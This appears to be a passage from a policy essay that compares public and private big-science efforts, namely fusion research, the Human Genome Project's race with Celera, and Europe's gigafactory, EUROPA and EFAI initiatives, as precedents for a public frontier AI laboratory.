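### What the companies owe to public laboratories

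*How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* (Graziano, 2026), also on the company's blog, traces CFS's approach to C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT that the US government funded. On 30 September 2016, C-Mod's last day of operation, physicists pushed it further than anyone had pushed such a machine. CFS then developed its magnets with MIT. Private research also contributed, since researchers at an IBM laboratory had discovered high-temperature superconductivity.

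ITER was probably one reason why C-Mod ran out of money and closed. ITER's share of the US fusion budget grew from about 22% in 2011 to 40% in 2014, and the congressional committees that set the budget feared it would crowd out other research. Governments that pay for a joint AI laboratory could likewise end up taking the money from smaller public groups with better ideas.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at a public laboratory in California, has done something that neither ITER nor any private company has: it released more fusion energy than it took to drive the reaction. In December 2022, NIF fired about 2 megajoules of laser light at a small capsule of deuterium and tritium and produced about 3 megajoules of fusion energy, a result physicists call ignition. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so NIF was nowhere near producing electricity.

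NIF was late as well. It opened in 2009, and its first campaign to reach ignition failed in 2012. But the US government had a reason to keep paying, because it uses the experiments to maintain its nuclear weapons. A single laboratory could also keep adjusting the lasers and targets without asking six other governments.

Projects with fewer partners can also run late. Only two partners, the EU and Japan, built JT-60SA, the largest tokamak now in operation. They inaugurated it in late 2023, years later than planned, partly because of a short circuit during testing in 2021. Fusion machines are evidently hard to build on time whoever owns them, and ITER's members made theirs harder to build by dividing both the parts and the authority to change them.

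## The Human Genome Project against Celera

The Human Genome Project, like ITER, spread its work over several countries, but its leaders could take work away from a laboratory that fell behind. It is also the one older case in which an international public consortium raced a private company, Celera, to the same result. Celera entered in 1998. Both sides announced drafts on the same day in June 2000, and the public project published a finished sequence in 2003.

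A genome is an organism's complete DNA. The human genome is about 3 billion chemical letters long, and sequencing it means reading the letters in order.

### The position in May 1998

In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a 15-year project costing about $200 million a year. Work began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy ran the American part. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. Eventually twenty centres in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China took part.

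The Human Genome Project was a much looser body than CERN or ITER. It had no treaty. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who managed the project for its main funders, point out in *The Human Genome Project* that it also had no central financial authority. They think it would not have worked so easily if heads of state and health ministers had organised it, rather than scientists talking to one another. It was also less multilateral than the list of countries suggests. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which is not a state, paid for 90% of the human sequencing, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

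More than halfway through its schedule, the project had finished 3% of the human genome, or 13% counting pieces that still had gaps. This was partly by design, because the project had spent its first six years on smaller genomes and better methods. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Sulston directed the Sanger Centre and detested Celera's plans, so his judgments of the company deserve some skepticism.

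On 8 May 1998 the project's leaders learned that Craig Venter, a biologist who had worked with them, was starting a company to sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, an instrument maker, was investing at least $300 million. It also owned ABI, which made the sequencing machines in almost every genome laboratory. Venter would get 230 of ABI's new model, which needed much less handling than the old one. He suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse instead.

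Newspapers reported that Venter would sequence the human genome for a tenth of the public project's $3 billion. The comparison was unfair, since the $3 billion also covered other genomes, new technology and research on ethics. Celera planned to leave the gaps that its automated process could not close, whereas the public project meant to close as many as it could, and that work made up at least half the cost of a sequence. But Sulston did not doubt that Venter could match or exceed the whole world's output of raw sequence. The project's American leaders feared that Congress would stop paying for work that a company had promised to finish sooner.

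### Two ways to read a genome

The machines of the time could read only about 500 letters at a stretch. The public project therefore worked in stages:

1. Technicians cut copies of the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters and grew each piece in bacteria. Biologists call these pieces clones.
2. They made a rough "fingerprint" of each clone and compared the fingerprints to find out which clones overlapped. This produced a map.
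3. From the map they chose a set of clones that covered a chromosome with as little overlap as possible.
4. They broke each chosen clone into fragments of about 2,000 letters and read them. A computer then reassembled the clone from the overlaps.
5. Finishers closed gaps and corrected mistakes until there was less than one error in 10,000 letters.

Celera's method, the whole-genome shotgun, skipped the mapping step. The company's staff broke the entire genome into random fragments, read both ends of each, and had a computer assemble all the readings at once. Because they knew roughly how long the fragments were, the computer could also use the approximate distance between the two readings in each pair.

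Repeated sequences were the main difficulty. They make up about half of human DNA, compared with about 2% in bacteria, on which Venter had used the method successfully. A reading from a repeated stretch may fit in many places. In the public method the computer had to find the right place within 150,000 letters, and in Celera's within 3 billion, 20,000 times as many. Phil Green of the University of Washington had published such objections the year before, in answer to a proposal by Gene Myers, who went on to work for Celera, and James Weber.

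The shotgun method was easier to automate. The map was slower, but it let the public scientists check their work as they went. It also let them divide the genome among countries, with each centre responsible for particular chromosomes or parts of them.

### The public side changes course

On 13 May, five days after the news broke, the Wellcome Trust's governors doubled the Sanger Centre's funding so that it could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. They could decide quickly because the application had been in preparation for months. Sulston and a colleague from the Trust flew to New York and announced the decision at a conference where the American scientists had been talking of defeat.

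The partners then spent the rest of 1998 arguing. Eric Lander, who ran the Whitehead Institute's centre in Massachusetts, wanted laboratories to sequence clones at random and map them afterwards, because mapped clones were arriving too slowly. Sulston thought this would wreck the division of labour and push out the smaller countries. He wrote to Francis Collins, who led the project at NIH, that Collins himself risked destroying the international programme. The Department of Energy had also drafted an agreement to work with Celera on three chromosomes, without telling the other partners. The agreement broke the partners' rules on releasing data, and the department's scientists withdrew in December under pressure from the others.

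The same meeting in December brought together the heads of the five largest centres, later known as the G5. Three of the centres were NIH-funded university or institute laboratories, one belonged to the Department of Energy, and the fifth was the Sanger Centre. Their heads began holding weekly conference calls.

In February 1999 the G5 met in Houston. The published plan was a draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence in 2003, but less than 15% of the genome was done. Collins (2001), in *Contemplating the End of the Beginning*, gives the estimate he brought with him. The five centres might manage up to 36 million readings a year. At 500 letters each and a success rate of 75%, that is 13.5 billion letters, or 4.5 times the length of the genome. Geneticists call this 4.5-fold coverage. If the readings fall at random, the share of letters that nobody reads is e⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1%. (The real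 share would be higher, because some stretches of DNA are hard to grow in bacteria.)

Collins therefore proposed a draft of 90% of the genome by spring 2000, about 18 months early. Some centres would have to increase their output tenfold within months, though experience suggested that increasing it more than two- or threefold in a year almost never worked. Robert Waterston, whose laboratory in St. Louis would have to supply most of the mapped clones, doubted that the plan was feasible. Sulston sided with Collins, and after most of a day the five agreed.

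The public project had fallen behind Celera in publicity, but it was probably no poorer. In March NIH had already awarded $81.6 million over ten months to its three large centres, and the Department of Energy had put $40 million into its own. The Wellcome Trust planned to give the Sanger Centre a further $77 million over the next year, according to Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*. Together that is nearly $200 million for about a year's work, while Celera's $300 million was meant to last three years.

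This concentration hurt the smaller partners. Five American centres that had taken part in the pilot stage received nothing in that round. The German, French and Japanese groups were surprised by the new deadline, and they could keep their parts of the genome only if they kept pace. André Rosenthal, who headed the institute in Jena, had risked his career to get the German government to accept free data release. He complained that the announcement made his group seem unnecessary.

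The centres also had to buy new machines, and most were the same $300,000 model that Celera used. At that price, Celera's 230 machines would have cost $69 million. Lander ordered 125, and the Sanger Centre began with 30. Perkin-Elmer supplied both sides, so it gained whichever side won. Its chief executive, Tony White, later said, "we set off an arms race". Its instrument business reported over $1 billion in sales in the year after Celera's launch.

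The new machines worked badly at first, and by September 1999 the project was well behind its own schedule. In November its centres celebrated their first billion letters of DNA in the public databases. By January 2000 they were reading 1,000 letters a second around the clock, and in March they celebrated their second billion.

### Open release as a way to compete

The public project published its sequence every day, under rules known as the Bermuda Principles. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, scientists and funders had agreed that any assembled stretch longer than one or two thousand letters should go into a public database within 24 hours. Participants also pledged not to seek patents on the sequence, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*.

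The Bermuda Principles predate Celera, so they did not begin as a response to it. Sulston and Waterston brought the practice of early data sharing from their work on a nematode worm, where, as Maxson Jones and colleagues show, it helped laboratories check quality and avoid duplicating one another's work. The rules were hard to reconcile with policy in Germany, France and Japan, which had to make exceptions, but NIH and the Wellcome Trust could insist on the rules because they paid most of the bills.

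After 1998, daily release also became a way to compete with Celera. Sulston backed the draft partly because published sequence, even unfinished, could no longer be patented as such, although companies might still patent uses of it. Each new batch also made Celera's planned subscription database a little less exclusive. Anyone could look up what each centre had deposited, so a laboratory could not hide that it was falling behind.

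Some of Celera's likely customers helped pay for a free alternative to one of its planned products. Celera had announced that it would sell a catalogue of common single-letter differences between people's genomes. In April 1999 ten large drug companies put in $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust $14 million, to find 300,000 such differences and publish them. The drug companies competed fiercely with one another, but each preferred a shared free database to paying to build its own.

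Openness also helped Celera, which could download the public data while keeping its own private. It had promised to release its sequence every three months. The public scientists objected that this was too slow. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". Celera then dropped the promise. When it opened its human data in 2001, academics could download a million letters a week without special permission. At that rate, downloading the whole sequence would have taken 56 years. Academics could apply for more, but nobody could pass the data on, and companies had to pay.

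Collins and colleagues say the real divide between the two sides was data release rather than technology. This is convincing, because during several attempts to merge the projects, the talks repeatedly ran into the question of who could use the result.

### A joint announcement and a disputed draw

On 26 June 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair presided over a joint announcement that both drafts were complete. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy had brokered the truce. Sulston later called the event dishonest to the extent that both sides had redefined "complete" to fit the date.

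Both groups published their scientific papers in February 2001. The public consortium refused to publish alongside Celera in *Science*, because the journal had accepted Celera's restrictions on its data, and went to *Nature* instead. The public draft covered more than 90% of the genome. Celera's paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, reports 27 million readings made in nine months, enough for 5.11-fold coverage. Celera's scientists also cut the public sequence into segments of 550 letters, which added 2.9-fold coverage of the regions the public project had reached, and assembled the genome from the combined data.

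Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2002), in *On the Sequencing of the Human Genome*, argued that Celera's sequence was not independent because of the way Celera had cut up the public data. Random reads leave gaps, and a computer cannot join pieces across a gap without other information. But cutting an assembled stretch into evenly overlapping segments leaves no gaps, so a computer can follow the overlaps and rebuild the stretch almost exactly. In their simulations, twofold coverage of this kind was enough to recover nearly everything. Celera could therefore have reproduced the public assemblies even though it had discarded the public map. They added that Celera had relied on public maps to place its pieces on the chromosomes.

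Myers and his colleagues at Celera replied in the same journal that they had cut up the public data to remove the consortium's assembly, and that the paired ends of their own fragments had determined how the pieces fitted together over long distances. In 2004 Celera's scientists published an assembly made only from the company's own sequence data, and its order agreed with most of the finished public sequence.

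Waterston and colleagues seem right that Celera's 2001 paper could not show what the company would have achieved without public data, because all of its assemblies included them. They were careful not to claim that the shotgun method could never work on a large genome, and the later assembly suggests that it could. Celera was a capable competitor, but when it tied with the public project in 2001, it had that project's results as well as its own.

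The public centres kept working after the draft. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished about 98% of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99% accuracy, more than two years ahead of the original schedule and under the original budget. Long repetitive stretches remained unread. Celera later stopped selling its sequence and gave the data to the public databases.

### Why the public project kept pace

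How much Celera sped up the public project is disputed. Collins calls the company an additional incentive and says most of the technical advances would have come anyway. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the chronology partly supports him. In December 1994, more than three years before Celera, Sulston proposed covering most of the genome by 2001. But his funders did not give him the money to sequence a third of the genome until Celera appeared. The public scientists already knew how to go faster, and Celera made it much easier to get governments and a charity to pay for it.

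Because the project had no treaty, the Wellcome Trust could double its grant without American consent, and NIH could concentrate funds on three centres without a vote by the other countries. At ITER a similar change would have gone to a council of seven members. The lack of a treaty also nearly split the project in 1998, because the Department of Energy was free to negotiate its own deal with Celera. But two funders provided most of the money and five laboratory heads held a weekly call, so they could settle such quarrels in weeks. Intelsat had also gained speed by giving a few participants most of the control, though it wrote this into its rules.

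Willing governments could copy this arrangement to build AI, perhaps with a foundation in the Wellcome Trust's role. It would work less well for overseeing AI, because inspectors need legal powers that an informal consortium cannot grant.

AI partly meets the condition that public projects can buy the machines they need. Nvidia gains from selling chips to both public and private customers, as Perkin-Elmer did from selling sequencers. But the computing budget of the European "CERN for AI" proposal is roughly a hundred times what Perkin-Elmer gave Celera. The Wellcome Trust could afford to respond to Celera from its own funds, but no charity could afford to do the same against a frontier AI lab today.

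The public project also had a head start. In early 1998 it included the world's two largest sequencing centres, the Sanger Centre and Waterston's laboratory, which had trained staff, published methods and eight years of preparation. A public AI laboratory would be the newcomer, as Celera was, but unlike Celera it could not read its competitors' results every morning. The genome race is therefore better evidence that a public project can hold a lead under pressure than that it can catch up.

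The clearest difference between sequencing the human genome and developing frontier AI is that the genome was a fixed target, while the AI frontier keeps moving. If the public centres had published a year after Celera, their sequence would have been just as useful to biologists. Sequencing was also easier to divide. Twenty centres could read different chromosomes with little contact, whereas the processors in a large training run have to exchange results constantly, which favours putting them in one place.

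Open release would probably also hurt a private AI lab less than it hurt Celera. Once the genome was free, a second copy was hard to sell. A free model of similar quality would push down a lab's prices, which is partly why open-weight models appeal to European governments, but the lab could study the published model and keep charging for a better one.

Racing was also fairly safe in 1999. The public centres released a draft full of gaps because they knew they could correct it later, and the main harm from an error was wasted research time. A public laboratory that rushed out a frontier model to keep up with private labs might not be able to correct the model if it proved dangerous, especially if the laboratory had followed the Bermuda Principles and let everyone download it.

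## Europe's joint attempts to build frontier AI

Unlike the public genome centres, which were ahead when Celera appeared, European governments that want to build frontier AI together are starting from behind. They have put most of the money into data centres for others to use. They have also chosen a consortium to train one large model on public supercomputers, and in December 2026 seven of them launched a joint research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). None of these efforts has yet produced a frontier model, so the evidence consists mostly of budgets, dates and a few small models.

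### From "CERN for AI" to gigafactories

A German industry association called for a European CERN for AI in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, according to The Decoder. By 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), had adopted the idea. The Commission committed to a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN, according to Science|Business.

The plan Ursula von der Leyen announced in Paris in February 2025 was mainly about computing. InvestAI was supposed to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories". European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* describes four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the publicly funded "AI factories" then being set up. Von der Leyen called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", according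 to European Interest's *EU’ InvestAI initiative will position Europe as a leader in AI*.

The gigafactories resemble CERN only slightly, because they would just sell computing time to start-ups, companies, universities and public authorities. One of those customers would still have to train the model.

The €200 billion also included less new money than it seemed to. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) breaks it down into €50 billion that the Commission assembled largely from existing programmes and €150 billion that private investors conditionally pledged over five years. She suspects that much of the private money was coming to Europe anyway. The Commission has few other options, because it works within a seven-year budget and cannot create new money for AI on its own.

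The EU opened the formal call for gigafactories on 30 July 2026, more than seventeen months after the Paris announcement. By then the plan had grown to up to seven sites. Under the terms reported in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026), up to €10 billion will come from EU and national funds and at least €20 billion from private investors. The terms also set a bid deadline of 12 November, awards in early 2027, and operation within 18 months of signing a contract. Eighteen member states are taking part. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026), operations will start in mid-2028, almost three and a half years after von der Leyen's speech.

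In late October the body running the tender extended the deadline so that member states could finish their national budgets and commit money. This was the second postponement, after the first moved the deadline from November to February, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026).

Funding and demand for the EU's planned AI factories are both uncertain. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's interviews with unnamed participants in the bidding, so its account needs some caution. It reports that only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now, and that the rest depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians have not agreed. Public money would nominally cover 34% of the cost, but only the chips qualify, so bidders must fund all the buildings,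 networks, staff and electricity themselves. Few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. Participants put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models, but the tender requires an even split.

A public laboratory that trained large models could fill some of that gap as a regular customer. But Europe planned the data centres first, and it is still unclear whether a laboratory will be ready to use them when they open.

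The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares the total with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026, about twenty times as much. This comparison understates the gap, because the European investment is spread over several years.

Dividing the money among seven sites makes the comparison worse for anyone who wants to train a single model. In an earlier round, bidders had proposed 60 sites in 16 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. With so many governments hoping to host a site, it would have been hard to get approval for a single very large centre. Electricity is also a constraint, since few places in Europe have enough to spare for all seven sites together.

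### EUROPA and its 500 billion parameters

The Commission moved faster when it only had to choose a winner and lend it computers. It launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026 and chose a consortium called EUROPA on 19 June. According to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026), the consortium's task is to build an openly available model that covers all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

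An Italian company, Domyn, leads the consortium, which includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The prize is up to 2.5% of a year's capacity on the supercomputers that the EU and its member states buy jointly through EuroHPC. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn has 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips of its own. It attributes the choice of Domyn over the better-known Mistral partly to Domyn's long experience of installing models on customers' own computers, so that nobody abroad can switch them off.

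By October the consortium was planning a model with about 500 billion parameters for release in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). That month Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters. Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using Leonardo, a European supercomputer.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed to train a model at six times its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Domyn Edge, that gives 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixtieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on as many tokens, would need about 4 × 10²⁵, or twice GPT-4's figure. aicentral says in *Sovereign Compute* that EUROPA will use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token.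 That would lower the total considerably, though Domyn may also train on more text, which would raise it.

The project looks feasible. Training would require 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which about 3,100 processors could complete in a year if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Domyn's own cluster has more processors than that. But EUROPA's parameter count is a poor guide to whether the model will be at the frontier. Its training run would be about the size of the one for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Better methods developed since then should make the new model much more capable than GPT-4, but the American labs have those methods too.

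aicentral raises a different worry, that Europe has staked its whole public effort to train a large model on one consortium, with no fallback if Domyn fails. That is true of the Grand Challenge, but dividing the prize would have left each winner with even less computing power. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, is more concerned about what happens afterwards. He says that Europe needs more investment and has to persuade its companies to use models developed there.

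### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI comes closer to what people usually mean by a CERN for AI. It began as the European *Frontier* AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025, around the time of a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty. In its commentary *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations welcomed it as the best-funded non-profit of its kind and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that in January it had the backing of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March.

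The launch came on 2 December, eight months late. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) names the seven founding states as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Libnanews gives the most detailed account of what they intend to set up:

- A European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, would pool the computing time that governments contribute. This is a legal form for joint projects of EU member states. Each state has to follow its own procedures to join, and others may join later.
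- The laboratory itself would be a non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It would hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

This division could avoid ITER's worst problem, the national agencies' control over contracts. Governments would give EFAI computing time and let the laboratory's managers decide how to use it. But they would still own the laboratory through the consortium, and a government that disliked its decisions might be slow to provide the promised computing time. CFG advised the founders not to require consensus for decisions, citing earlier European ventures as a warning.

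Private partners have promised about €800 million over five years. The founding partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The private contribution combines money, computing time and engineering help, and the launch announcement does not specify the cash share. The French presidency estimates the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion.

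The research plan covers models of the physical world ("world models"), new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools that speed up science. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as where a box will end up when a robot pushes it. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes the aim as technology beyond today's large language models. "Future" may therefore be a more accurate name than "Frontier", although Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* presents the project as a laboratory for frontier models.

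The founders plan to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, they must create both legal entities, choose a director and reserve the computing time. They have not decided which licences will apply to the laboratory's results and models. They say they want open science but also hope researchers will found companies, and those aims can conflict when a result is valuable.

An advisory committee will help choose the director and the first research topics. Its scientists and entrepreneurs serve in a personal capacity, like the physicists who planned CERN. EFAI would benefit from a provisional organisation like CERN's, so that work could start before the legal formalities are complete. At least sixteen months will separate the first announcement from the start of work. Over sixteen months, METR's time horizon grows about fivefold if it doubles every seven months, and sixteenfold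 if it doubles every four.

### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. They have not yet committed themselves to it.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours equal about 11,400 processors running without a pause. How much they could compute depends on the chips. Assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Then:

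100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

aicentral reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in February 2026 against 13,800 Nvidia chips in a new data centre near Paris.

| | Processors | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Domyn's own cluster | 5,760 | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |
| EFAI's possible public computing time | 11,400 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Mistral's data centre near Paris | 13,800 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
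| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 13 × 10²⁶ |

(Domyn's and Mistral's real totals are probably higher, since the newest chips are faster than the assumed one. The same may be true of the public machines by 2027.)

Seven governments are considering an offer of slightly less computing power than one mid-sized French company has in its data centre. This would still be a large amount by academic standards, and in principle it could support seven training runs the size of GPT-4's every year. If the states contributed equal shares on separate machines, each share would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations a year, almost exactly the amount needed for one such run.

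Frontier labs probably train their models with far more computing power than EFAI would have. The labs do not publish figures for their latest models, but CFG says the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year. If so, a run in 2027 would cost about 150 times as much as one in 2023. Even if chips had not become any cheaper to use, that budget would buy about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, some twenty times EFAI's yearly allowance. This is only an extrapolation, and the labs may have shifted spending from single large runs to other kinds of training. At its yearly allowance, EFAI would also need seven years to reach Forethought's proposed limit of 10²⁷ operations.

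The computing hours also need to be at one site, because 11,400 processors in one building are more useful for a large training run than the same number spread across seven countries. The governments have not said which sites would contribute. LUMI-AI, a supercomputer that EuroHPC has ordered for Kajaani in Finland, is one candidate, because Finland and Poland belong both to EFAI and to the six-country consortium that will host it. IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026) gives its price as €387.8 million and its delivery date as the second half of 2027. The purchase shows that European states can buy large computers together, but the machine will also have to serve academic scientists, start-ups and industry. *Compute for Good*, written when EuroHPC had eight supercomputers in operation, concluded that EuroHPC's resources were unlikely to help European companies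 train frontier models.

The allowance may be enough for EFAI's stated aims. Researchers comparing new learning methods need many medium-sized experiments, which can run on separate machines.

### Money, pay, secrecy and time

A laboratory that did try to match the companies would need a much larger budget. In its older plan for a CERN for AI, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposes spending €30–35 billion on computing over three years, or at least €10 billion a year. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year, less than a sixtieth of that. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* says the purpose is to build AI that people can trust, and argues that Europe needs a large public project because its markets and investments are fragmented.

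Europe has proposed to raise almost exactly this sum for the gigafactories, but it would be spread over as many as seven sites and many customers, with private investors who expect a return. The CFG plan would devote it to one laboratory. Europe could therefore afford a joint laboratory on the scale that CFG wants, but governments would have to agree to give most of the money to one institution, and probably to put up much more of it themselves.

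Europe might not be able to keep paying for frontier training. CFG cites an Epoch AI estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to carry it out. If costs then grew 3.5-fold each year, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $12 billion in 2029. CFG sees this as a reason to enter now, before the price becomes prohibitive, but it could equally be a reason to stay out, because a public laboratory that entered in 2027 would face the same rising costs every year afterwards. Costs cannot keep growing this fast for very long, but nobody knows whether the growth will stop before Europe can no longer afford to continue.

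Staff would be expensive too. The original announcement promised competitive salaries and scientific freedom. The median OpenAI researcher already uses about $600,000 worth of AI agents a year at list prices. The private partners' entire yearly contribution, about $180 million, would cover agents for only about 300 such researchers and leave nothing for salaries. A non-profit also can't offer its staff shares that might make them rich. EFAI's plan to let researchers found companies may partly make up for that, and some scientists would accept less money for the freedom to publish. EFAI would probably find it easier to attract people who want to explore new ideas than engineers who can keep a huge training run working.

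Secrecy is the hardest requirement to reconcile with the present plans. CFG wants the laboratory to do security-sensitive research in-house and expects spies to target it. Yet EFAI's founders favour open science and intend to use public supercomputers built for many users. LUMI-AI, for instance, will let separate groups share the machine, with extensive remote access. Engineers can isolate users from one another, but an unreleased frontier model would be easier to protect in a building that nobody else used. EUROPA avoids most of this problem because the consortium will publish the model, although it will then lose control over what people do with it.

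Another drawback of building new infrastructure for a laboratory is the time it takes. A private company can sign a contract as soon as it has the money. Mistral arranged its loan in February 2026, and by the end of July it was running one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, according to WPXI's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. Over the same months, the gigafactory programme only reached the stage of opening its call for bids. The comparison is not quite fair, because a gigafactory would be about seven times larger than Mistral's data centre.

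An "Airbus for AI", modelled on the precedent that the Oxford Martin blueprint cites, might be quicker because it would presumably rely on firms that already have engineers and customers. At the Paris meeting where governments launched EFAI, eight companies, including Airbus, ASML, Siemens and Mistral, promised a separate set of joint projects. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) lists computing capacity from Mistral and ASML, centres for designing chips, and models for testing vehicles. These projects suit the firms' existing businesses, but apart from the computing capacity, they would do little to create a European competitor to OpenAI.

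### Following with open models

Europe could also aim to stay a little behind the frontier and give its models away. A follower can copy published methods, skip experiments that others have shown to be useless, and build on a model that another developer has released. If the frontier premium is small, such a model would protect European governments from a repeat of the Mythos episode at a fraction of the cost of matching the labs.

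By this argument, though, Europe can get this protection without training any models, as long as others keep publishing good ones. A hospital or ministry can download an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, run it on its own computers, and keep using it whatever Beijing or Washington decides. (Italy and Czechia have restricted remote access to DeepSeek's models, which is different from running a local copy.) A European model has to offer something more, such as good command of Maltese and Lithuanian, known training data, or insurance in case Chinese companies stop publishing. Those are sensible reasons for EUROPA, but they do not require it to be among the world's best models.

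Private European companies have not kept up either. Mistral has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to an AP report carried by WPXI. The company reached a valuation of $13.7 billion in early 2026, has its own chips and customers, and does not have to consult member states. Its difficulties suggest that public ownership is not Europe's main obstacle. Capital, electricity and a shortage of large customers affect both public and private developers. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited by AP.

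Mistral has still produced more than the joint public projects. Its models are on the market, whereas EUROPA exists only as a plan and a 4-billion-parameter model from its lead company. But a private company may not stay European. The Canadian company Cohere bought Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known AI developer, in April 2026. Nobody can buy a consortium of states, which is an advantage if the purpose is secure access.

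Both private and public European developers would depend on the United States for chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, and LUMI-AI will use AMD chips. The US government could restrict new deliveries, but it could not easily switch off chips Europe already owned.

### Looking for a method that needs less

EFAI's founders hope to find something that the labs have missed. Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is pursuing a similar aim on its own. SPRIND's *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* (2025) announced a competition for new European labs. According to the OECD, the competition offers €125 million to up to ten teams over 24 months, with at most €27 million for any one team. Up to three winners should then be able to raise €1 billion each. Ten full awards would cost €270 million,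 so most teams will have to drop out before the end.

This approach suits a body with a small budget. Private investors tend to avoid research with distant commercial uses, and a non-profit does not have to release a product every few months. CFG thinks freedom from this pressure to "release or perish" would let researchers take larger risks. If current methods reached a limit, a laboratory that had spent years on alternatives might suddenly become valuable.

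A laboratory that hopes new methods will let it do without large amounts of computing power would eventually need that power anyway, because a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. SPRIND plans for this by expecting the winners of its competition to raise far more money than the competition gives them. EFAI has no comparable second stage so far, although computing time at a gigafactory could provide one.

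The other objection is that the American labs could use the discovery first, as CERN did with Brookhaven's strong focusing. If a European laboratory published a more efficient way to train models, companies with many times its computing power could apply it within weeks. Publishing might still be the right choice if the discovery made AI more reliable, because everyone would gain when the labs adopted it. But if the purpose is to reduce Europe's dependence, the laboratory would do better to delay publishing its most useful results.

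Some of EFAI's advisers think the funding is too small. Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine-learning researcher on its advisory committee, was one of 59 entrepreneurs and scientists who published an open letter two weeks before the launch. "We cannot win a heavyweight fight with featherweight budgets," they wrote, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). They want the EU's 2028–2034 budget to include a large sum for AI, some of it for jointly funded research institutes, and warn that whatever the current negotiations leave out will not exist before 2035.

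## The United Nations' AI panel and dialogue

Seven European states are preparing to build AI together, but the 193 members of the United Nations have so far agreed only to study and discuss it. They created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to review the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause. They also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference where governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body can inspect labs or make rules, so they are overseers only in a weak sense. The panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023.

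### Three years from the first advisers to the first report

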